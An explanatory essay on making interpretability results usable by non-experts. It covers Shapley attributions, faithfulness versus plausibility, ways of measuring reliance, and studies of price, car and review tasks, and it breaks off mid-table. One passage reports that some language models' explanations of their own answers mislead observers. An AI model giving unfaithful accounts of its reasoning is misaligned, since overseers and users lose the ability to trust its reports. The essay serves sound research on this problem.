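# Turning interpretability research into interfaces that non-experts can act on

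## What has to happen between a model's internals and a person's decision

Interpretability research tries to explain how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Such a model is a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. A large model calculates its answers using billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one, and even its makers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers have built many tools for examining these calculations, often under the name explainable AI. The tools produce scores, coloured maps, vectors and diagrams.

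Specialists can read interpretability results, but most of the people affected by a model's outputs are non-experts. They have no training in machine learning, though they may know a great deal about another field, as a cardiologist does. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports, based on interviews, that engineers and data scientists were the main readers of explanations of single predictions, which they used to check a model before release, and that end users seldom saw these explanations.

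More recent figures suggest that researchers still give end users little attention. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% included a user study. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 of whom had trouble explaining their results to end users.

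### What the methods produce

Some methods study a model without looking inside it. They feed it many inputs, record the outputs, and work out which parts of the input mattered. The result may be a score for each input, a similar past case, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Anyone who can send the model inputs can use these methods. Heat maps on images are a partial exception, since many of them use calculations inside the network, but they too describe the input, by showing which pixels mattered.

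Other methods examine a model's internals. The neural networks behind today's chatbots pass text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this process for the company's chatbot, Claude, which turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers and then produces words as output. Activations carry information about what the model is computing, but a person who looks at one sees only a few thousand decimals. Researchers therefore train probes, which are small classifiers that detect one property from an activation, or search for directions in the numbers that are associated with a behaviour such as flattery.

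Interpretability methods usually need direct access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models tend to keep private. The results are also hard to use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that does not help even a developer looking for a fault. Software for exploring activations also assumes a research background (*PatchLens*, 2026).

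### A feature attribution, worked by hand

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input feature, that measure how far each feature pushed a prediction up or down. It was the most common type of explanation in the practitioner survey, where 24 of the 34 respondents had used one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put many such methods into one form: start from the model's average prediction, add one number per feature, and arrive at the prediction for this particular case. To find the numbers they borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The score of feature i is

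φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features without i. v(S) is the average prediction given only the features in S, and the square bracket is the change in that prediction on also learning feature i. The weights w(S) make the sum a plain average over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

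A hypothetical clinic uses a model to estimate the chance that a patient will miss an appointment. The model relies on two facts, and a quarter of the clinic's patients fall into each cell of this table.

| | No earlier missed appointment | Earlier missed appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Lives nearby | 4% | 16% |
| Lives far away | 8% | 52% |

The model's average prediction is 20%, but its prediction for a patient who lives far away and has missed an appointment before is 52%. Learning the distance first raises the expected prediction from 20% to 30% (the average of 8% and 52%), and learning the history then raises it to 52%, so distance contributes 10 points and history 22. Learning the history first raises the expected prediction to 34%, and learning the distance then raises it to 52%, so history contributes 14 points and distance 18. Averaged over the two orders, distance contributes 14 points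 and history 18, which together account for the rise from 20% to 52%.

The order matters because each fact raises the risk far more when the other is present. In a linear model whose features vary independently, the order would not matter, and each score would be the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley scores satisfy three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Exact scores take a lot of computation because even thirty features form more than a billion sets, so software estimates the scores, often by assuming that the features are independent.

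### Four audiences

How much use the clinic's two scores are depends on who receives them, and above all on what that person is able to do.

People subject to a decision, such as loan applicants, cannot change the model and usually encounter it only once. They can contest the outcome, correct a mistake in their data, or change something about their situation and try again. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes a bank of more than 50 user questions, drawn from interviews with 20 designers. Besides "Why?", its categories include "How to be that?", which people ask when they want a different result. A list of attribution scores does not answer that question. *Information That Matters* (2024) observed that explainability researchers had not yet studied in much depth either the people subject to decisions or the domain experts who use these systems.

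Doctors, social workers, and other professionals who receive advice from a model must decide in each case whether to follow or override it. They often have information about the case that the model lacks. According to Orgad and colleagues, these professionals need explanations in the terms of their own field. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of active pixels does not show.

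Chatbot users make smaller decisions, and many more of them. They accept an answer, check it elsewhere, rephrase the question or give up, often within seconds. Some interfaces could also let them adjust how the chatbot behaves.

The people who configure chatbots have more power than any of these. They can rewrite a chatbot's instructions, run more tests, or decide not to release it. A teacher may write the standing instructions for a tutoring bot, or a shop owner may choose the tone of an assistant that thousands of customers will use. Writing instructions in plain English takes no engineering, and many of the people who do it have no technical training, though published lists of audiences tend to classify this work as engineering.

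### Five steps

For an explanation to improve a decision, someone has to measure something true of the model, choose which part of it to show, and display that part. The person making the decision then has to read the display correctly and be able to take a better action than the one she would have taken without it.

Suppose the clinic employs a nurse who follows up with patients at risk of missing their appointments. Her screen shows the 52% and marks both distance and history as reasons. She understands that the figure is so high because the two are combined, and she books the clinic's minibus for the patient instead of sending another text message. All five steps worked in this case, but any one of them could have failed on its own.

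The measuring step fails if the software estimates the scores badly and returns, say, 2 for distance and 30 for history. The later steps can still work. The screen is clear, the nurse reads it correctly, and she phones to stress the importance of turning up. Her response is sensible given the scores, but the scores misrepresent the model.

Even if the scores are right, selection fails when the screen has room for only one reason. It will show "missed an earlier appointment", because 18 is more than 14. That reason does rank highest, but a patient who has missed an appointment and lives nearby has a risk of 16%, which is below average. The screen also leaves out the one reason the clinic could do something about.

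A display can fail just by omitting a minus sign. For the patient who lives nearby, the same calculation gives −14 for distance and +10 for history. A screen without signs would show "distance 14" for both patients, and a nurse who reads it accurately might send the minibus to someone who lives two streets away.

Even with a good display, people can easily misread a score. "Distance +14" is an average over the orders in which the facts could be learned, not a forecast of what happens when one fact changes. Readers may naturally take it to mean that transport would cut the risk by 14 points, to 38%, but the model's estimate for a nearby patient with the same history is 16%. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman notes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that people who rely on Shapley-based scores in practice often misunderstand them.

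The nurse may understand the explanation fully and still have no better action to take. The clinic may not own a minibus, or it may already telephone every patient above 40%, so the explanation changes nothing. Or patients from the outlying villages may miss appointments because they work shifts, so that distance predicts absence without causing it and a free ride would not help. Attribution methods cannot settle whether distance causes absence, because their scores only describe the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe the same failure in medicine, where a heat map correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help her decide what to do next. Hullman complains that studies in the field often stop at what she calls "upstream" outcomes, such as whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive, and never examine the decision.

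### Faithful and plausible

Failures of measurement are the hardest for a non-expert to notice, because a false explanation can be just as convincing as a true one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

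Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay person to accept flawed reasoning that a doctor would spot.

Better decisions also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, distrust those answers, and do better at their task, although every highlight misrepresents what the model did. Such a display might be good enough for someone who only needs to know whether to accept an answer, but it would be useless or even harmful to someone who wanted to contest the decision.

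People cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model works, because they would need to know that already. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, commonly by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. The tests rely on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and models.

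The clinic's model consists of only four numbers, so the clinic could print the whole table. With thirty yes-or-no facts, the table would have over a billion cells. Any display would have to leave out nearly all of them, and what remained would mislead for some patients. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness by degree rather than treat it as all or nothing. Liao and Varshney go further and defend approximation as a kind of translation. They argue that a rough rule may be enough to predict what a model will do, though not to diagnose a fault in it. That seems right as long as the action doesn't depend on what was left out. At the clinic it does, because the reason to send the minibus is the interaction between distance and history, which a single score per feature hides.

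Language models can also simplify technical output by rewriting it in ordinary prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues see promise in this because the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible, but they warn that the prose may leave things out or invent causes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help an observer, on average, predict what the model will do, but about 7% of the explanations from the most advanced models misled all five of the other models that served as observers.

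### What people want from an explanation

The other half of the problem is what people count as an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed work from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another, and criticized most AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions instead.

His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another they expected. If a program labels a picture as a spider and the user expected a beetle, the useful answer is that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. The answer doesn't need to mention the number of wings. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes the same point with birds. A magpie's white colouring distinguishes it from another bird, but its beak and feathers don't, because both birds have them.

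The nurse misread the Shapley scores because they compare a patient with the average patient. She wants to know why this patient is at 52% when yesterday's, who had also missed an appointment, was at 16%. Only distance explains that difference, but the scores rank distance below history.

Explanations are also selective. People expect one or two causes out of many, and they prefer causes to bare probabilities. Explanations are social too, because an explainer fits the answer to what the listener already knows and the listener can ask again. A fixed screen can't adapt to its reader or answer further questions. Miller doubts that most lay users could interpret a full chain of causes from an AI model, however well it was presented. He also notes that an explainer who mainly wants to win trust may do better with a convincing cause than with the most likely one. Choosing causes this way tends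 to produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful.

Miller's evidence comes from how people explain things to each other, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses about software than as a design manual. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) applied contrastive and selective explanations to algorithmic decision-making, using six ways of explaining the same loan denial, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

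## How to measure whether an explanation improves decisions

The clinic could test its new screen in three ways. A programmer could check the scores against the model. Volunteers could try to predict the model's output from the scores. Or the nurse could use the screen for a randomly chosen half of her patients, and the clinic could count the missed appointments in each half. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into these three levels, and researchers still use its terms.

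### Evaluation with and without people

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as picking the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output, or saying what would have to change to get a different output. In application-grounded evaluation, researchers measure how well the intended users do the real task. For this last kind, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people would have helped.

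Researchers have good reason to start with tests that don't involve people. They can run these calculations inexpensively, repeat them for every version of a method, and use them to test faithfulness, which readers cannot judge. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, calls such tests "functionally grounded" and warns that they can be very hard to design for explanations that score input features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation without people most appropriate when experiments have already shown that people understand that type of explanation. They also allow it when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

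Proxy measures such as brevity and faithfulness can fail to show whether an explanation helps people. A short explanation may be obscure, and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) notes that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

Simulated people have a similar weakness, because real people might do better or worse than they do. In one of their own tests, Guo, Ustun and Hullman had a language model act as an auditor judging whether another model's training data included toxic comments. The simulated auditor saw up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more readable parts. Five features raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, though the first three already held nearly all the useful information.

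### What each outcome can show

People's satisfaction with an explanation may predict whether they will keep using a tool, but it is poor evidence that they will make better decisions with it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) describes many evaluations that simply asked people whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

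Stated trust is also an opinion, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice in a decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more also followed its advice more. They used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". An interface that raises trust may therefore reduce checking, so increased trust is a poor measure of success.

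Simulatability, a person's ability to predict the model's output, comes closer to understanding. But a nurse who correctly predicts that the model will output 52% may not know whether 52% is right for her patient. Researchers call such prediction a proxy task because it stands in for the decision. Buçinca and colleagues warned in the title of a 2020 paper that "proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading". Guo, Ustun and Hullman list that paper among the studies that found little evidence that explanations improve decisions.

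Calibration is how closely a person's beliefs about a system match a reference measure of its behavior. That measure may be the system's accuracy or, for the personality charts discussed later, a chatbot's measured trait scores. People can also be badly calibrated about themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation of it. The prediction raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8%. The explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%) but made them significantly more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done far better by copying its predictions.

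Decision quality is the most important outcome, but a better average score does not show that people have learned to spot bad advice. A study of used-car prices illustrates the difference.

### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had some experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none did it professionally. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from a language model, GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers. The researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

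Every decision falls into one of four cells. Overriding right advice is underreliance, and following wrong advice is overreliance. Across all 3,840 decisions, the shares were:

| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% |
| Advice wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% |

Appropriate reliance means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, so the score is 54.2 + 9.7 = 63.9%. Because there are only two possible answers, this is also the share of correct decisions. A participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. The actual score was lower because participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7% (75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9).

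The AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong advice, so measuring how well participants told them apart requires dividing these shares by the row totals. Participants overrode 27.7% of the right advice (20.8 / 75) and 38.8% of the wrong advice (9.7 / 25), so they could tell the two apart somewhat, but not well enough to break even. When an AI is right 75% of the time, people break even only if they override wrong advice at three times the rate they override right advice. These participants' ratio was 1.4. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the required ratio is nine, so overriding becomes harder to justify as systems improve.

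Mishra and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four versions of the screen. The simplest showed only the overall advice. Another added two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. A third added a written explanation instead, and the fourth added both the verdicts and the explanation.

| Screen | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Score |
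|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants scored 5.1 points higher with the fullest screen than with the simplest, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Following more of the right advice added 7.2 points, and catching less of the wrong advice took away 2.1. Telling people to agree with the AI more often would have produced almost the same pattern. Mishra and colleagues connect this to what Schoeffer and colleagues call the blind-adherence paradox, in which people make better decisions simply by deferring to a system that is usually right. If participants had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fullest screen would have lowered their score.

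Showing the separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other. On those listings, it raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Although the display was accurate, participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation that the advice was right. Agreement did not support that conclusion, because both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the verdicts agreed or not.

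### Separating discrimination from willingness to follow

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to keep the two effects apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice-taking. The hit rate HR is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate FAR is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Two numbers follow:

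d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and about 1 for someone who accepts 69% of the right advice and 31% of the wrong. Bias, c, is negative for people inclined to accept advice and positive for people inclined to reject it.

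For the car study, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.31 for the simplest screen and 0.38 for the fullest, while c moves from −0.31 to −0.56. Discrimination barely changed, but the lower c means that willingness to follow rose a good deal.

That calculation is rough because Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and the car study did not record first answers. Its figures therefore include people who would have given the same verdict without advice, and they mix skill at pricing cars with skill at judging the AI. To avoid both problems, researchers have to ask for each person's own answer before showing the advice.

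Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. From these averages, d′ is about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and c is about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to change their minds. Explanations did not clearly help, as the team found no consistent change in either number across 16 conditions in which the AI also explained its answer.

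They also tested a procedure that does not require anyone to judge advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. In simulations built from the same data, this procedure did better than showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points on average. It also did better than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons and worse in three, all three from a task in which unaided people did little better than chance. The second person adds cost and is needed in 22% to 49% of cases. An organization considering an explanation interface could reasonably compare it with paying for a second opinion.

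### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

The four-cell table classifies decisions in hindsight. If a doctor follows advice that has a 90% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, she is counted as overrelying on the AI, even though she made the best choice available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. It defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own.

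Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, so exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right on 45 of the 50 sharp scans but only 15 of the 50 blurred ones. Always following the model would give 60 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker would follow the model on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right. The actual doctor follows the model on 40 sharp scans and 30 blurred ones, choosing which ones at random within each group. On average she gets 60 right, the same as if she had always followed the model.

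She has lost 20 correct decisions for two reasons. She followed the model 70 times when 50 would have been best. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it exactly 70 times would do so on all 50 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, and get 72 right. Guo, Wu and colleagues call the 8 decisions between 80 and 72 reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often. They call the 12 between 72 and 60 discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong scans. Telling this doctor to be more sceptical could recover at most 8 of the 20. To recover the rest, she would have to learn that the model does badly on blurred scans.

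In a well-known experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test and found that explanations did not improve their results. They suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and confirmed that participants had followed the AI too often, but found that this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should help people recognize when the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

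The same approach can show whether an experiment is worth running. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat explanations as means to an end, which have value only if they improve a specific decision. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who already sees all the details of a case and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation that software computes from those same details. An explanation can help real people only because they get less out of the details than they could. So the researchers distinguish three quantities:

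- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the details of each case, compared with making the same choice every time.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain which people's unaided decisions do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is the actual difference in people's results with and without the explanation, measured in a randomized experiment.

Jessica Hullman recommends estimating the first two before showing anyone the explanation. If either is small, the experiment will probably find no effect, however good the explanation is. In a reanalysis of a study in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, the explanations added almost nothing to what readers had already worked out, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Even explanations written by human experts had an effect of about zero, so there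 is little reason to attribute the result to the algorithm.

These methods need a correct answer for each case and a rule for scoring decisions, and some decisions have neither. One reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. A score based on regret would count that as a worse decision, though she may have good reasons for it. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases in which researchers have specified the decision wrongly.

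### What a convincing experiment needs

The essential comparison is between advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. If the control group gets no advice, the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations did not improve it further.

A second control group should see a placebo, an explanation that looks real but has no useful content. According to Mishra and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues showed in 2019 that placebo explanations can increase trust. They may also change decisions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, some participants saw heat maps highlighting the words that mattered to the model, while others saw random words highlighted. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate that the real heat maps raised accuracy by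 10 percentage points and the random ones by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Without the placebo group, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from knowing which words mattered.

The AI being tested also has to make mistakes, including some that an attentive person could catch. If it is always right, any display that makes people more compliant will look like an improvement. Large errors deserve special attention, because showing lay people how an apartment-price model worked made them less likely to notice its worst errors. But a realistic error rate can be hard to study because it may produce too few errors. If the advice in the car study had been right 99% of the time, only about 38 of the 3,840 decisions would have involved wrong advice, too few to compare four screens. Researchers can include extra errors, report the two override rates separately, and recalculate the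 score for the error rate that users will encounter. The recalculated score may still be off, because people may be less watchful when errors are rare.

Real stakes are harder to reproduce. Participants in the car study received a fixed £2.50 with no bonus for accuracy, and they never learned whether their answers were right. None was about to buy one of the cars. People with something to lose might have studied the listings more carefully. The participants were at least plausible users, unlike those in many studies. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

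Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers cannot choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Mishra and colleagues predicted that separate verdicts would help most when they disagreed, and reported that the estimate was in the opposite direction. Their positive result for explanations needs more caution. It passed the one-sided test they had registered (p = 0.025), but the usual two-sided margin of error just reaches zero. The gain was only about 3 points, and the experiment was only large enough to reliably detect effects of at least 3.7 points.

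### How rarely researchers run such tests

Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of them had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, that the team had expected 30% to 40%.

The true figure is probably higher. The search required a word like "human" or "user" directly before a word like "test" or "evaluation", so it would have missed an abstract that only said "we recruited 200 participants". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues more recently counted 11%. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found 97 core papers with human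 evaluations from five years of research. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's search found.

The quality of these studies may be a bigger problem than their number. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 lacked a comparison with a baseline, placebo explanations, a discussion of limitations, or enough detail for others to reproduce them. In most, the participants and settings also bore little resemblance to real ones. They blame these flaws and too much reliance on functional evaluation for how little the field knows about the value of its methods. Among the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human test, some tested only two or three experts, and 13 did not report the number of participants.

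## Showing lay people how a price model works

A simple model's formula should be the easiest explanation to get right. It is completely faithful because the formula is the model, so nobody has to estimate any scores. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing such a formula helps lay people. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, with a model's predictions as a guide.

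### The same predictions, shown in four ways

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone saw the same apartments, described by eight features such as bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. Four groups also saw the predictions of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. The model used only bathrooms and floor area for two of these groups, and all eight features for the other two. Within each pair, only one group saw the coefficients. A fifth group had no model.

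The two-feature model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two-feature model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000. The eight-feature model kept the same two coefficients and constant, and added six coefficients. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

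Participants practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measured how closely they followed it. Following the model closely was wise for the first ten of these twelve apartments. The last two had odd layouts that led the model to predict prices far too high, so a large gap between participants' own estimates and the predictions meant that they had noticed the mistake.

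People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its coefficients. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of $50,000. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that having a model reduced people's average error from about $331,000 to about $232,000. The model alone had an average error of about $200,000, and most participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

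The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × 350,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who could not (p = 0.003). The researchers had invented the apartment, so it has no true price. The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People who saw the coefficients priced it less accurately than people who did not, but they did not stay reliably closer to the model's figure, so this evidence is weaker.

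### Why people missed the mistake

The three later experiments changed the procedure to find out what had gone wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Did visible coefficients make people worse at correcting the invented apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Guess the model's prediction, see it, then estimate the price | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
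| 3 | 1,000 | Estimate all twelve prices before hearing of the model, then revise | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | See the prediction, then estimate; half also saw a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no with it |

The second experiment ruled out the possibility that New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The third suggested that the order of events mattered. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula could work out a figure near $1.5 million, which stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People without the formula tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and that lower guess stayed on their screen. In the third experiment, everyone could see their own earlier estimate.

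An anchor of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap came back in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step. The gap closed when the researchers told participants, in red text, that the apartment had "an unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the coefficients overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment itself.

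Their results only partly fit this idea. If overload were the cause, participants shown eight coefficients should have missed the mistake more often than those shown two, but the number of features had no strong effect on error detection. An early pilot of the third experiment suggests another explanation. Participants saw the model after each apartment, and those with the two-feature formula began to give estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. They seem to have learned the formula and adopted it as their own way of pricing apartments. The wording of the instructions, "each bathroom is worth $350,000", may have encouraged this because it sounds like a fact about the housing market. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, since a warning would help in either case.

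Of the five steps from model to action, measurement could not fail here, and people read the two-feature formula well enough to predict with it. The problem was in selection. The screen showed how the model worked in general but left out the one fact that mattered for this apartment, that the formula does badly on such layouts. The warning added that fact. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were odd, and a property website would need a second program to find them. They suggest building such a program but did not test one.

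### Explanations that make people agree

The price model was much more accurate than the people it advised. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that the AI had the same advantage in many studies where explanations had seemed to help, so people could have become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. The team therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate.

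They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered law-school admission questions, on which the AI scored 65% and unaided people had scored 67% in a pilot. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw either highlights on the words in a review that had most influenced the AI's answer or a short written argument for an answer to a law-school question. Participants earned a bonus for each correct decision. In the review tasks, they could not earn the higher bonuses by copying the AI.

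On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone, and 88% with highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

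On book reviews, however, the highlights raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. People easily spotted most of the AI's mistakes on books, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing these obvious mistakes made people harder to persuade.

Another version of the interface highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended. But doubting the AI only helps people who can then find the right answer, and their total accuracy did not rise.

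### Making people think first

In the third apartment experiment, people had to commit to a price before they saw the model. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar interventions, which they call cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgement. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

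Everyone who had the AI also had an explanation, which listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated the benefits of each replacement. Some participants saw all this at once. The cognitive forcing groups had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. These were the results for picking the ingredient to remove on meals where the advice was wrong:

| | Followed the wrong advice | Made another mistake | Picked the right ingredient |
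|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown at once | 64% | 27% | 8% |
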